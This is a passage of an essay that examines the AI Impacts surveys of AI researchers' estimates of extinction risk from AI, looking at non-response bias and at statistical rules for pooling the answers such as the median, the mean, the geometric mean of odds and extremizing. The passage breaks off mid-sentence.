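A reader who still wants to defer must decide how to use several incompatible answers from the same experts. One option is to average them. The means of the four 2023 questions average just under 15%, and the medians a little over 6%. AI Impacts averages the answers from its two formats for dates in this way. Averaging makes sense if each wording imperfectly measures one underlying opinion and some errors are too high and others too low, but that is doubtful here. The four questions concern different events, one of them conditional on HLMI, and all four ask for percentages. If asking for percentages inflates estimates of small risks, it inflates all four, and averaging does not correct the error.

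A reader could try to correct for the incoherence in the answers. Grace reasons that if the typical respondent gives 5% to extinction within a hundred years, the group must think the risk over all time is at least 5%. By the same logic, the 10% median for extinction through loss of control would put the group's estimate of the general risk at 10% or more, but the median answer to the general question was 5%. The inference is valid for coherent respondents, but the 2023 answers show that these respondents were not coherent.

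Reporting a range is more candid than reporting a single figure. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the medians ran from 5% to 10% and the means from 9% to 19.4%, depending on the wording. In odds, the highest mean is about two and a half times the lowest. Quoting this range assumes that the wordings AI Impacts happened to try cover the reasonable possibilities. A range that included the format that uses odds and mentions lightning might reach down to a fraction of a percent or lower, and would be of little use to the reader.

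The remaining option is to keep only the order of magnitude and conclude that AI researchers typically put the risk between 1% or 2% and about 20%. This rightly ignores the difference between 5% and 10%, since in 2023 only a few respondents in every hundred separated the two medians. It is also the option closest to Grace's own advice to treat the answers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis and not to act on the exact numbers. It assumes less about the respondents than the other options do, because they need only have meant that the risk was more than negligible and less than likely.

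Even so, the reader's rough figure assumes that researchers are far less sensitive to the format than the graduates were. If switching to odds lowered researchers' answers by two orders of magnitude instead of six, the median of 5% would become 1 in 2,000, and the rough figure would be wrong by more than its margin of error. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random quarter of its next respondents to answer in the form "1 in X", with lightning among the examples for half of them.

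## Who answered and who did not

Of the 18,459 people AI Impacts reached in October 2023, 15,681 did not answer its survey. A reader who wants to defer to AI researchers in general has to assume something about the opinions of those 15,681. If those opinions differ on average from those of the people who answered, the survey's figures are off for the group as a whole, even if every respondent understood the question and meant the number they gave. Statisticians call this error non-response bias.

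When some people don't answer a survey, the resulting error in a mean or percentage is the share who didn't answer multiplied by the difference between those who did and those who didn't. If 15% answer and the two groups differ by two percentage points, the result is off by 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 points. If 60% answer but the groups differ by 20 points, the result is off by 8. So a response rate of 15% does not show that a survey is biased. If the 2,778 researchers who replied had been a random sample, the survey's estimate of the share holding any given opinion would be accurate to within about two points.

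A low response rate leaves more room for bias. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 57.8% of respondents to the question on long-run impact gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. From the responses alone, we can conclude only that between 9% and 94% of everyone invited would have said the same, depending on whether none or all of the people who didn't answer agreed. Both extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about why people didn't answer.

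Grace and colleagues point out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. They cite Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and led them to expect about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. That answers the complaint that AI Impacts recruited unusually poorly, but a normal response rate doesn't prevent bias.

### The case against the sample

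Dietterich, who declined the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He liked some of them, but thought the survey focused on how much people should worry rather than on careful analysis of the risks. If researchers who think the danger is exaggerated also tend to think the survey is misguided, they will decline more often than others, and low estimates will be underrepresented.

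Van Erven regretted taking part because he thinks vague talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. If people like him skip the next survey, its sample will include fewer sceptics.

The critics also suspect that worried researchers are more eager to answer. Grace largely concedes this for people who work on preventing AI catastrophes. She writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that they often know of the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and that a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited.

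AI Impacts has received money from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity, and some critics think this influenced the questions. The funding could also affect who answers, if researchers who dislike the movement recognise the sender and delete the e-mail.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually respond when strangers e-mail her asking for more work. She suspects that the survey therefore attracts people who get less e-mail and people who are keen to be heard, and so more junior researchers. She also objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, which is a separate problem because it affects who was invited.

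### What AI Impacts offers in reply

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most recipients had little basis for accepting or declining according to their views on extinction. It did name some of the team and their institutions, and it linked to earlier surveys, which recipients could have looked up. Grace thinks this influenced few people. In 2022 she tried several combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its alarm about AI. The combinations of logos all had response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment.

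The record of who opened the survey supports her. Of the 18,459 people, 3,270 opened it, and 492 of them left without answering anything. The 15,189 who didn't open it never saw the questions, at least not through their own link, so the questions can't have put them off. Dietterich is unusual among those who declined because he read the questions first.

Of the 2,704 people who answered the long-run impact question, about 1,563 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more. Another 492 people looked at the survey and left without answering. If all of them would have given less than 5%, including them would bring the share down to 49% and the median below 5%. But if 35 of them would have given 5% or more, that would be enough to keep the median from falling below 5%. Grace adds that people could see only the first three pages without answering, and that extinction first came up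 on the third page.

About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace works through a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the second extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at about the 47th and 45th percentiles, and both are still 5%.

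She also concludes from these figures that the topic did not repel many researchers, since more of them would have quit when they reached it. This is weaker evidence, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 for it has a reason to finish that someone who hasn't opened the e-mail lacks. It also applies only to 2023. In 2022, 73% of those who started the survey finished it.

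AI Impacts offered a reward to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. It first offered $50 or an equivalent to a pilot group of 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered the reward responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, along with an advance notice and at least four reminders. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes.

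The team also looked up public information about a random sample of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, which suggests that Mitchell is right about who answers. But seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. People in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate, and respondents who took their first degree there gave higher extinction estimates, so a higher response rate from Asia would raise the figures.

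Differences like these do not change an average much. Women were about a tenth of the sample. If they should have been 10% of respondents but were 6.6%, and if their mean answer were five points below the men's, correcting the balance would change the overall mean by less than a fifth of a point. However, public profiles show researchers' employers and citations but not their opinions of AI risk, and two researchers with identical profiles may differ on whether to answer.

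### Respondents who had thought little about it

Grace treats the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a rough upper limit on the AI safety community's share of the sample. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the other respondents would have done so too.

Her main argument concerns the respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to have taken the survey out of worry about it. Yet their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 5%, the same as the whole sample's.

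This is good evidence that committed worriers do not produce the 5%, though it doesn't show that such lightly considered answers deserve deference. It is weaker evidence about researchers who stayed away because they reject the whole subject. Some of them, like Dietterich, have clearly thought about it, and many would have ticked "a lot" or "a great deal" and then given a low number. Their absence is therefore most likely to have distorted the answers of the group that had thought most, whose median was 9%. The group that had thought little may be fairly typical of its kind.

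### How different the others would have to be

The argument so far has been about whether bias is likely. It is also possible to calculate how much bias it would take to change the result. The median of everyone AI Impacts invited is at least 5% if at least half of them would have given 5% or more. Respondents were 15% of the total, and 57.8% of them did. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have done so, the condition is

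0.15 × 0.578 + 0.85 × x ≥ 0.5,

which gives x ≥ (0.5 − 0.15 × 0.578) / 0.85, or 48.6%.

So the median stays at 5% or more if at least 48.6% of the non-respondents would have given 5% or more, which is 9.2 points below the respondents' own share. Of every 1,000 people invited, 150 answered, about 87 of them with 5% or more and 63 with less. If the 1,000 were evenly divided, then 17% of the more worried half answered the survey, and 13% of the less worried half. If the gap in response rates was any wider than that, the median researcher's answer was below 5%.

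A ratio of 17 to 13 is not large, and the difference between industry and academic researchers was larger. But an employer can affect whether someone has the time or permission to answer a survey, while an opinion about extinction can hardly affect whether someone answers an e-mail that doesn't mention it. A difference of a third is possible, but a threefold difference would be very hard to believe.

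In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them gave as one reason the consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. Grace says something like 10% of non-respondents might be avoiding the survey because of their opinions, though she thinks this is too high. If 10% is right for 2023, if all of these people would have answered below 5%, and if the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then 52% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, and the median would stay at 5%. It would fall below 5% if such people made up more than about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of twelve is 17%, slightly above that. Twelve volunteers out of many thousands are far too few to settle the question, but their answers do not rule out a median below 5%.

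Unlike the median, the mean for the whole group shifts whenever non-respondents differ from respondents on average, by 0.85 points for each point of difference. If the people most eager to take part are also the most alarmed, they can raise the mean considerably without changing the median.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* for estimates of how large the bias might be. Another commenter suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering them $100 each, hoping to get a better response rate for less than the roughly $138,000 that AI Impacts may have spent on rewards. This would save money only if fewer than 1,380 people accepted. The survey team replied that it had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, the response rate fell.

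Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. A cheaper test would compare people who answered the first invitation with those who needed several reminders. If the people who needed reminders gave lower estimates, those who never answered probably would have too.

### The December 2024 round

The fourth survey leaves less room for error. About a tenth of those invited replied, and 51% of the respondents gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. The median for everyone invited is at least 10% only if at least 49.9% of non-respondents would have said the same, since (0.5 − 0.1 × 0.51) / 0.9 ≈ 0.499. That is about one point below the respondents' share. If people who would give at least a 10% chance replied at a rate of 10.2% and everyone else at 9.8%, the true share among those invited is 50%, the minimum for a median of 10%.

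With 1,489 answers, the standard error of the 51% is 1.3 points, so even a perfectly representative sample could easily have produced a median of 10% when the true median was lower. The 2023 figure of 57.8% is about eight standard errors above one half, so non-response bias is the only plausible way the true figure could be below one half.

The rise between the two rounds may also reflect who answered. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and the share of respondents who gave 10% or more on the direct extinction questions rose from 46.5% to 51%. If opinion had not changed and the 2023 sample was unbiased, response rates of 11% among the more worried researchers and 9% among the others would produce the whole increase.

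The mean of 18.2% depends heavily on the 26% of respondents who gave 25% or more. If, for illustration, their answers averaged 50%, the others' answers averaged about 7%. If people in the first group were also twice as likely to respond to the survey as people in the second, they would make up 15% of all researchers, and the mean for all researchers would be 13.5%.

Response bias would have to be far stronger for the true typical estimate to be negligible. A quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less. For the true median to be as low as 1%, people with higher estimates would have to have responded about three times as often as everyone else. Correcting for bias could therefore quite easily lower a median of 10% to 5%, or one of 5% to 2% or 3%, but hardly to a fraction of a percent.

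The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports AI Impacts' explanation that these companies now publish less at the six venues where it finds researchers to survey. A higher response rate would not correct this, because many of these companies' staff are not on the list. SMARTmania reports on interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

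## Median, mean and other ways to combine the answers

A reader who has chosen a wording and accepted the sample still has to combine hundreds of answers into one number. For the general extinction question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The difference between them is larger than the difference between the medians, or between the means, of any two of AI Impacts' four wordings.

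Statisticians and philosophers call the reader's task opinion pooling. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), the classic review of the subject, covers both groups that want to reach a common opinion and outsiders who consult experts. The reader is an outsider, so she needs the figure most likely to be accurate, whether or not the researchers would accept it as a compromise. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no rule suits every case, because the best choice depends partly on whether people formed their opinions from the same information.

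Suppose seven researchers answer the general extinction question with 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 70%. These answers are invented, but they have the same median as the real 2023 answers and almost exactly the same mean.

### The rules and their formulas

The answers are p₁ to pₙ, where n is the number of people. The panel's median is the fourth answer, 5%. When n is even, the median is the midpoint of the middle two answers.

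The arithmetic mean, which the literature also calls the linear pool, is

m = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The panel's seven answers add up to 113.1%, so their mean is 16.2%. A reader who trusts some researchers more than others can multiply each answer by a weight, with the weights totaling 1, and add up the results.

A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and the k highest answers and averages the remaining n − 2k. Without the 0.1% and the 70%, the panel's mean is 8.6%. Removing two answers at each end brings it to 5.7%, and removing three leaves only the median.

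The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Convert each answer to odds, o₁ to oₙ, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and p = o/(1 + o).

Averaging the log odds gives the same result. The panel's log odds are −6.91, −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.10 and 0.85. Their average is −2.97, which corresponds to 4.9%.

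The geometric means of the probabilities themselves don't add up to 100%, so they have to be rescaled. The geometric mean of the seven probabilities of an extinction-level outcome is 4.0%, and that of the seven probabilities of no such outcome is 78.7%, for a total of 82.7%. Dividing each figure by the total gives 4.9% and 95.1%, the same result as taking the geometric mean of the odds. A comment in the forum discussion *Aggregating forecasts* stresses this rescaling and works through a case in which one person forecasts an 80% chance of rain and another 99%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and their geometric mean corresponds to 95.2%.

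Extremizing is an adjustment that comes after pooling. It pushes the pooled probability p further from 50%, towards whichever end of the scale is nearer:

t(p) = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ], with a greater than 1.

This multiplies the log odds by a. With a = 1.5, the panel's 4.9% becomes 1.1%, and with a = 2.5 it becomes 0.06%.

The rules differ most in how much a single extreme answer can change the result. The table shows the effect of changing one of the seven answers at a time.

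| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer 0.0001% | Lowest answer 0% | Highest answer 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean (one off each end) | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 16.1% | 16.1% | 20.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0% | 8.1% |

If one respondent's answer drops a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the mean falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the geometric mean falls by more than half.

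### If one of them is right

Suppose the reader believes that one of the seven researchers has the right probability, but she has no idea which one. By the ordinary rules of probability, her own figure should be one seventh of 0.1%, plus one seventh of 1%, and so on, which is the mean. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who knows nothing about the subject, hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and can't tell whom to trust. The mean of those two answers is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

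The difference is larger when the experts are further apart. Suppose one mountain guide puts the chance of an avalanche on a slope at 20% and another puts it at one in a million. The mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.05%. A skier who can't tell which guide knows the slope should give each a 50% chance of being right, so she should act on about 10%, even if the second guide's estimate is much smaller.

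Dietrich and List argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair way to represent a group but not as a good way to use its evidence. That seems too strong for the skier. She is uncertain which guide's judgment to use, and averaging over that uncertainty is the correct calculation. Their objection is stronger when every answer contains part of the truth, so there is no single right one to find.

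The mean also keeps probabilities consistent across outcomes, which is why the five means for the long-run impact question add up to 100%. Dietrich and List set out a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted averages are the only rules that meet two conditions. The pooled probability of an event must depend only on the probabilities that people gave to that event, and when everyone gives the same probabilities, the pooled probabilities must match theirs.

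Geometric pooling fails the first condition, which matters for a survey that asked about extinction both with and without a list of alternatives. Suppose one researcher gives 80% to a good outcome, 10% to a bad one and 10% to extinction, and another gives 10%, 80% and 10%. Both put extinction at 10%. The geometric pool also gives 10% if the reader pools only "extinction" and "no extinction". But it gives 15% if she pools all three outcomes and rescales them to add up to 100%, because the researchers' disagreement about good and bad outcomes lowers the pooled figures for both. The mean is 10% either way.

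Grace and colleagues took their date for high-level machine intelligence from an average curve, which is also a linear pool. So when people quote "5% risk" and "2047" together, the first figure is a median and the second comes from a linear pool.

Weighting the answers could improve their mean, but there is little to base the weights on. Dietrich, writing about how groups should form beliefs, quotes Genest and Zidek's remark that weights distinguish between experts only in "vague, somewhat ill defined ways". The reader might give extra weight to researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI, but she would have to decide how much.

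### Pooling before or after shared evidence

Suppose all seven researchers read about an experiment whose result is four times as likely if AI will eventually cause an extinction-level outcome as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their odds by four. Their answers become 0.4%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 17.4%, 30.8%, 57.1% and 90.3%.

The reader can pool these new answers, or pool the old ones and then apply the factor of four. The geometric mean gives 17.0% either way. The mean gives 29.6% if she pools the new answers and 43.5% if she applies the factor to the old mean.

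This property of the geometric mean is called external Bayesianity. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the geometric pool, which he calls the logarithmic opinion pool, is the only rule that has it. Dietrich and List describe the conditions needed for uniqueness as technical and not compelling in themselves. But they think the property is desirable when everyone has the same information, partly because without it someone could influence a panel's conclusion by choosing when to release a piece of news.

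The mean gives two answers, 29.6% and 43.5%, because the experiment is also evidence about whom to trust, if one of the researchers is right and the reader doesn't know which. The researcher at 70% thought a result like this about three times as likely as the researcher at 0.1% did, so the reader should now give the first about three times as much weight as the second. Averaging the researchers' new answers with weights adjusted in this way gives 43.5%, the same as updating the old mean. Averaging them with equal weights gives 29.6%, which leaves out what the experiment showed about whom to trust.

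External Bayesianity supports the geometric mean only if the reader intends to trust everyone equally whatever happens. That is reasonable if she thinks the researchers are equally competent and disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently, but not if she thinks only some of them have understood the problem.

*Support for Geometric Pooling* describes another problem with the mean. Someone who hears other people's probabilities could update on them as evidence, as a Bayesian would, or average them with her own. If everyone started from the same probability, a weighted average that gives everyone some weight can't match the Bayesian result except in trivial cases.

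*Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey of the field, judges rules by the goals they serve as well as by formal properties like these. The reader's goal is accuracy, and the best rule for that depends on how one measures error. One measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Another is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A lower score is better on both.

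A reader who adopts the answer of one of the seven, picked at random, has an average Brier score of 0.081 if no catastrophe happens and 0.758 if one does. Using the mean instead lowers these scores to 0.026 and 0.703, an improvement of 0.055 either way, and no other figure guarantees as large an improvement. Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds guarantees the largest improvement over the random choice, 0.19 in both cases.

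If the event happens, forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% both get a Brier score of almost exactly 1, but their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 13.8. A reader who thinks the difference between these two probabilities matters a great deal has a reason to prefer the geometric mean, provided she also thinks the researchers meant that difference when they wrote their answers.

### Answers of zero

A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that 25% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, so the geometric mean of the survey's answers is zero if those 0% answers are taken literally.

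Dietrich and List define geometric pooling only for people who give every possible outcome a probability above zero, because the rule has no result if one person gives 0% and another gives 100%. But AI Impacts let people answer zero, so the reader has to decide how to handle those answers.

Hardly any of these researchers can have meant zero literally. Someone whose probability was exactly zero couldn't raise it in response to any evidence, even an AI already exterminating people. The zeros are presumably small numbers rounded down, as Grace accepts for many of them, but nobody knows how small.

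The geometric mean of odds then depends largely on the number that replaces each answer of 0%. Published figures for the 2022 question are a median of 5%, a mean of 14%, 48% of respondents at 10% or more and 25% at zero. An invented sample of a hundred people matches all of them: 25 answer 0%, 20 answer 2%, 7 answer 5%, 24 answer 10% and 24 answer 45%. Anyone who rounds to the nearest whole percent writes 0% for any probability below 0.5%. Replacing each zero with 0.5% gives a combined probability of 5.3%. Using 0.1% gives 3.6%, 0.0001% gives 0.7%, and one in a billion gives 0.1%.

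She could also drop the zeros, which would double the estimate to 11.1%, but that means ignoring a quarter of the experts because they were the least worried. The mean barely changes under any of these replacements, and the median doesn't change at all.

The geometric mean of the survey answers depends mostly on what the reader assumes about people who wrote 0%. Its sensitivity to small numbers is an advantage when forecasters choose carefully between 0.1% and 0.01%, but when researchers answer a questionnaire in percentages, it gives the most influence to the answers that reveal least about what the respondent thinks.

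### What the median leaves out

The median is the easiest rule to defend if the concern is careless answers. If a researcher types 70 when he means 7, answers 0% out of irritation, or writes 99% to make a point, his answer affects the median only by being above or below it. As long as fewer than half of the answers are absurd, the median stays within the range of the sensible ones.

For a yes-or-no question with an odd number of respondents, the median also gives the same result whether you combine the answers before or after updating on shared evidence. The new evidence in the example leaves the seven researchers in the same order, so the median is still the same researcher's answer, which rises from 5% to 17.4%.

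The median gets this protection by discarding information. If three researchers answer 0.1%, one answers 5% and three answer 6%, the median is 5%. If the last three answer 90% instead, the median is still 5%, although nearly half the panel expects a catastrophe. The mean rises from 3.3% to 39.3%. A reader who was no more worried by the second panel than by the first would be deferring to one researcher rather than to all seven.

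Another problem with medians is that they may not add up to 100% when a question has more than two outcomes, as the 75% total for the long-run impact question showed. Rescaling those five medians to total 100% raises the 5% for "extremely bad" to 6.7%. This correction is small, but its only justification is that the total must be 100%.

A trimmed mean lets the reader choose a compromise between the mean and the median by deciding how many of the highest and lowest answers to remove. For the panel of seven, her choice moves the result from 8.6% to 5.7%. In a survey with as many high answers as AI Impacts received, trimming a twentieth from each end would remove typing errors and answers meant to provoke, but leave most of the people at 25% or more. Trimming a quarter from each end would remove nearly all of them, and it is doubtful that a quarter of the field are outliers.

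### Extremizing

Pooled forecasts tend to be too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why.

Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 90%, an error can raise a forecaster's answer by at most ten points but lower it by as much as ninety. Errors that are equally common in both directions therefore pull the mean towards 50%. When the best estimate is low, as most people believe it is for extinction, the same effect raises the mean. Suppose the seven researchers would all settle near 5% if they thought hard enough, and their answers differ only because of random errors that are symmetric in log odds. Then the mean of 16.2% is more than three times too high, and the geometric mean of 4.9% is about right. Baron and colleagues note that the median also avoids this effect.

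Their other explanation is that each forecaster has seen only part of the evidence. A forecaster who knows this will sensibly hold back and say 60% where her own evidence might suggest 75%. If many forecasters hold back and each has seen different evidence, the group knows more than any of them, and its forecast should be further from 50% than the average. This affects the median and the geometric mean as well as the mean. In Baron and colleagues' model, each forecaster multiplies her log odds by some fraction c, and the correction is to multiply the pooled log odds by 1/c. If every forecaster has reduced her log odds by a third, c is 2/3 and the right multiplier, a, is 1.5.

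The model assumes that people hold back towards 50%, which makes sense when a question has two options and nothing favours either. It makes much less sense for extinction. A researcher who feels ignorant about the subject is unlikely to start from even odds. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as a move away from a prior probability, the figure people would give before considering their own evidence. If L is the pooled log odds and L₀ the log odds of the prior, the adjusted figure is

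L₀ + a(L − L₀).

With a prior of 50%, L₀ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The panel's 4.9% becomes 1.1% when a is 1.5. But suppose the researchers all started from 1%, because most feared catastrophes never happen, and their own evidence moved the average up to 4.9%. Extremizing with the same factor then gives 10.4%. The reader can't tell whether to raise or lower the figure without knowing where the researchers started, and AI Impacts didn't ask them.

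Dietrich and List consider the extreme case in which people share a prior but have entirely separate evidence. In their example, a panel of climate experts all put some event at 90%, each because private information raised a much lower prior. The group's probability should then be above 90%. Similarly, if every expert arrives at 10% through independent evidence against the event, the group's probability should be below 10%. Their rule for such cases, multiplicative pooling, multiplies the probabilities together and corrects for the shared prior, which would otherwise be counted once for each person.

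On a yes-or-no question, multiplicative pooling is the formula above with *a* equal to the number of people. For the panel of seven, it gives about one in a billion with a prior of 50%, 4.2% with a prior of 5%, and 99.9% with a prior of 1%. None of these figures is believable, because the method assumes that each person's evidence is independent, while AI researchers read the same papers and their evidence overlaps heavily. Extremizing relies on a milder version of the same assumption.

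Baron and colleagues also found questions for which the best value of a was below 1, which moves the pooled figure back towards the middle. Presumably the forecasts on those questions were much too extreme to begin with. AI researchers have no track record of forecasting catastrophes that would show whether their forecasts tend to be too extreme or not extreme enough.

### Tests on questions with known answers

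On questions whose outcomes are known, extremizing (moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1) often improves accuracy. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested ways to combine more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. Their rule averages the log odds and then adjusts the average with a single parameter. It beat several widely used alternatives.

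Forecasting researchers have also compared the rules on 899 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The table gives the logarithmic scores both with all forecasts weighted equally and with recent forecasts weighted more. For comparison, someone who answered 36% to every question, the share that turned out to be yes, would have scored 0.652.

| Rule | All forecasts equal | Recent forecasts count more |
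|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.439 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.418 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean, extremized by about 1.5 | 0.391 | 0.350 |

The order is the same in both columns. But the choice of rule mattered less than the choice of which forecasts to weight more, since the plain mean with extra weight on recent forecasts did better than the unweighted geometric mean. AI Impacts' respondents answered once each, at about the same time, so the survey's answers can't be weighted by recency.

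The evidence for extremizing is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers chose the factor of about 1.5 because it worked best on these same questions. In an earlier comparison on 847 Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 gave a worse logarithmic score than no extremizing. Metaculus forecasters were markedly too cautious until about 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early questions would have been too large for the later ones.

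In a 1978 experiment, eleven groups of four people answered a hundred general knowledge questions, and the geometric mean of odds performed about as well as the mean. The answers lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two methods seldom differ much.

These tests are weaker evidence for the extinction question than they would be for next year's elections. More than a third of the events on Metaculus happened, whereas many answers to the extinction question are 0% or 1%. The rules diverge most at such low probabilities, which also have the fewest resolved questions for comparing the rules. The forecasters in the tests also got feedback and often revised their numbers, while AI Impacts' respondents got no feedback and gave their extinction estimates during a short questionnaire.

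The rules can't be scored on the extinction question itself either, because it takes many questions to tell a good rule from a lucky one, and this question will have one outcome at most. If the twenty-first century ends without a catastrophe, 1% will have scored better than 5%, and 5% better than 16.2%, but 16.2% could still have been the right probability. If a catastrophe does happen, the highest figure will have scored best.

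The tests suggest that much of the ordinary disagreement between forecasters is error that is roughly symmetric in log odds, because otherwise the geometric mean and the median wouldn't have beaten the mean so regularly. A reader who thinks AI researchers disagree for similar reasons should lean towards the lower figures. She should not borrow an extremizing factor, because the right value differed between groups of forecasters and even within one group over time.

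### Matching the rule to the source of the disagreement

To combine the panel's seven answers, the reader has to decide why one researcher answers 0.1% and another 70%. If they have rival theories of how advanced AI will behave, and one of those theories is roughly correct, she should use the mean, 16.2%. If they see the same evidence and understand it about equally well, but misjudge its strength in random ways, she should use the geometric mean of odds, 4.9%. If many of them wrote down a number without much thought, the median of 5% is safest. Extremizing is right only if each researcher knows something important that the others don't, which is unlikely among people who attend the same conferences and publish in the same places.

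Answers within one panel can differ for more than one reason. Suppose the four researchers at 5% or below share one theory, the three at 10% or above share another, and the differences within each camp are random error. The reader can then take the geometric mean of odds within each camp, which gives 1.0% and 30.7%, and average the two in proportion to the camps' sizes. The result is 13.7%, closer to the mean than to the median. But this method sorts the researchers by their answers, so the two camps were bound to be far apart. The reader would need to sort them by their reasons, but AI Impacts didn't collect those.

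For the actual survey, the median seems the best starting point for the reader. The answers to the different wordings contradict each other, many respondents may have given small percentages as figures of speech rather than estimates, and the geometric mean depends on a guess about what number should replace the zeros. Each of these problems affects the median less than it affects at least one of the other rules.

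But she shouldn't discard the mean, because some of the disagreement probably is about which theory is true. She can average the median and the mean, weighting the median by her confidence that the disagreement comes from careless or random error and the mean by her confidence that it comes from rival theories. If those weights are three quarters and one quarter, the result is 7.8% for the general question of 2023 (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 16.2%) and 12% for the pooled answers of December 2024, which had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%. With equal weights, the results are 10.6% and 14.1%.

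## What the wide spread of answers tells a reader

A combined figure such as 7.8% or 12% doesn't show how far apart the answers were. For the general extinction question of 2023, Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 23 percentage points and an interquartile range of 19. With a mean of 16.2%, the standard deviation could have been at most 37 points, and only if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%. The answers to the long-run impact question were closer together, but one respondent in ten still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

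Researchers may not realise how much they differ. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts varied widely.

### Disagreement and doubt

A panel of ten people who all answer 10% has the same mean as a panel where nine answer 0% and one answers 100%. Members of the first panel share the same doubt, while members of the second are all certain and one contradicts the other nine. A reader who defers to the second panel would want to know who answered 100% and how that person reached the answer.

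The real survey lies between these extremes, and we can estimate where. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event of probability p is p(1 − p), which is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%. A reader who adopts the mean of 16.2% has an uncertainty of 0.136. That is the sum of the respondents' average uncertainty, 0.083, and the variance of their answers, 0.23² or 0.053. So about three fifths of her uncertainty comes from the researchers' own doubt and two fifths from their disagreement. If she could find out which researcher had the right probability, her uncertainty would fall by about two fifths on average.

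For HLMI, each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities, so AI Impacts can see how unsure each person was. For extinction, each person gave only one number, so a 10% from someone who has weighed the question for years looks the same as a 10% that someone made up on the spot. The organisers of the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people how confident they were in their estimates, and AI Impacts could do the same.

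### How much 1,321 answers are worth

The survey's large size makes its mean more accurate only to the extent that individual errors cancel out. Suppose the available evidence supports a particular probability, and each researcher's answer is that probability plus an error. The errors then have a standard deviation of 23 points. If they are independent, the error of the mean has a standard deviation of 23/√1321, or about 0.6 points. In that case the wide spread hardly matters, because the mean will almost certainly be within two points of the probability the evidence supports.

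Now suppose that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.1, which is weak. The standard deviation of the mean of n answers is

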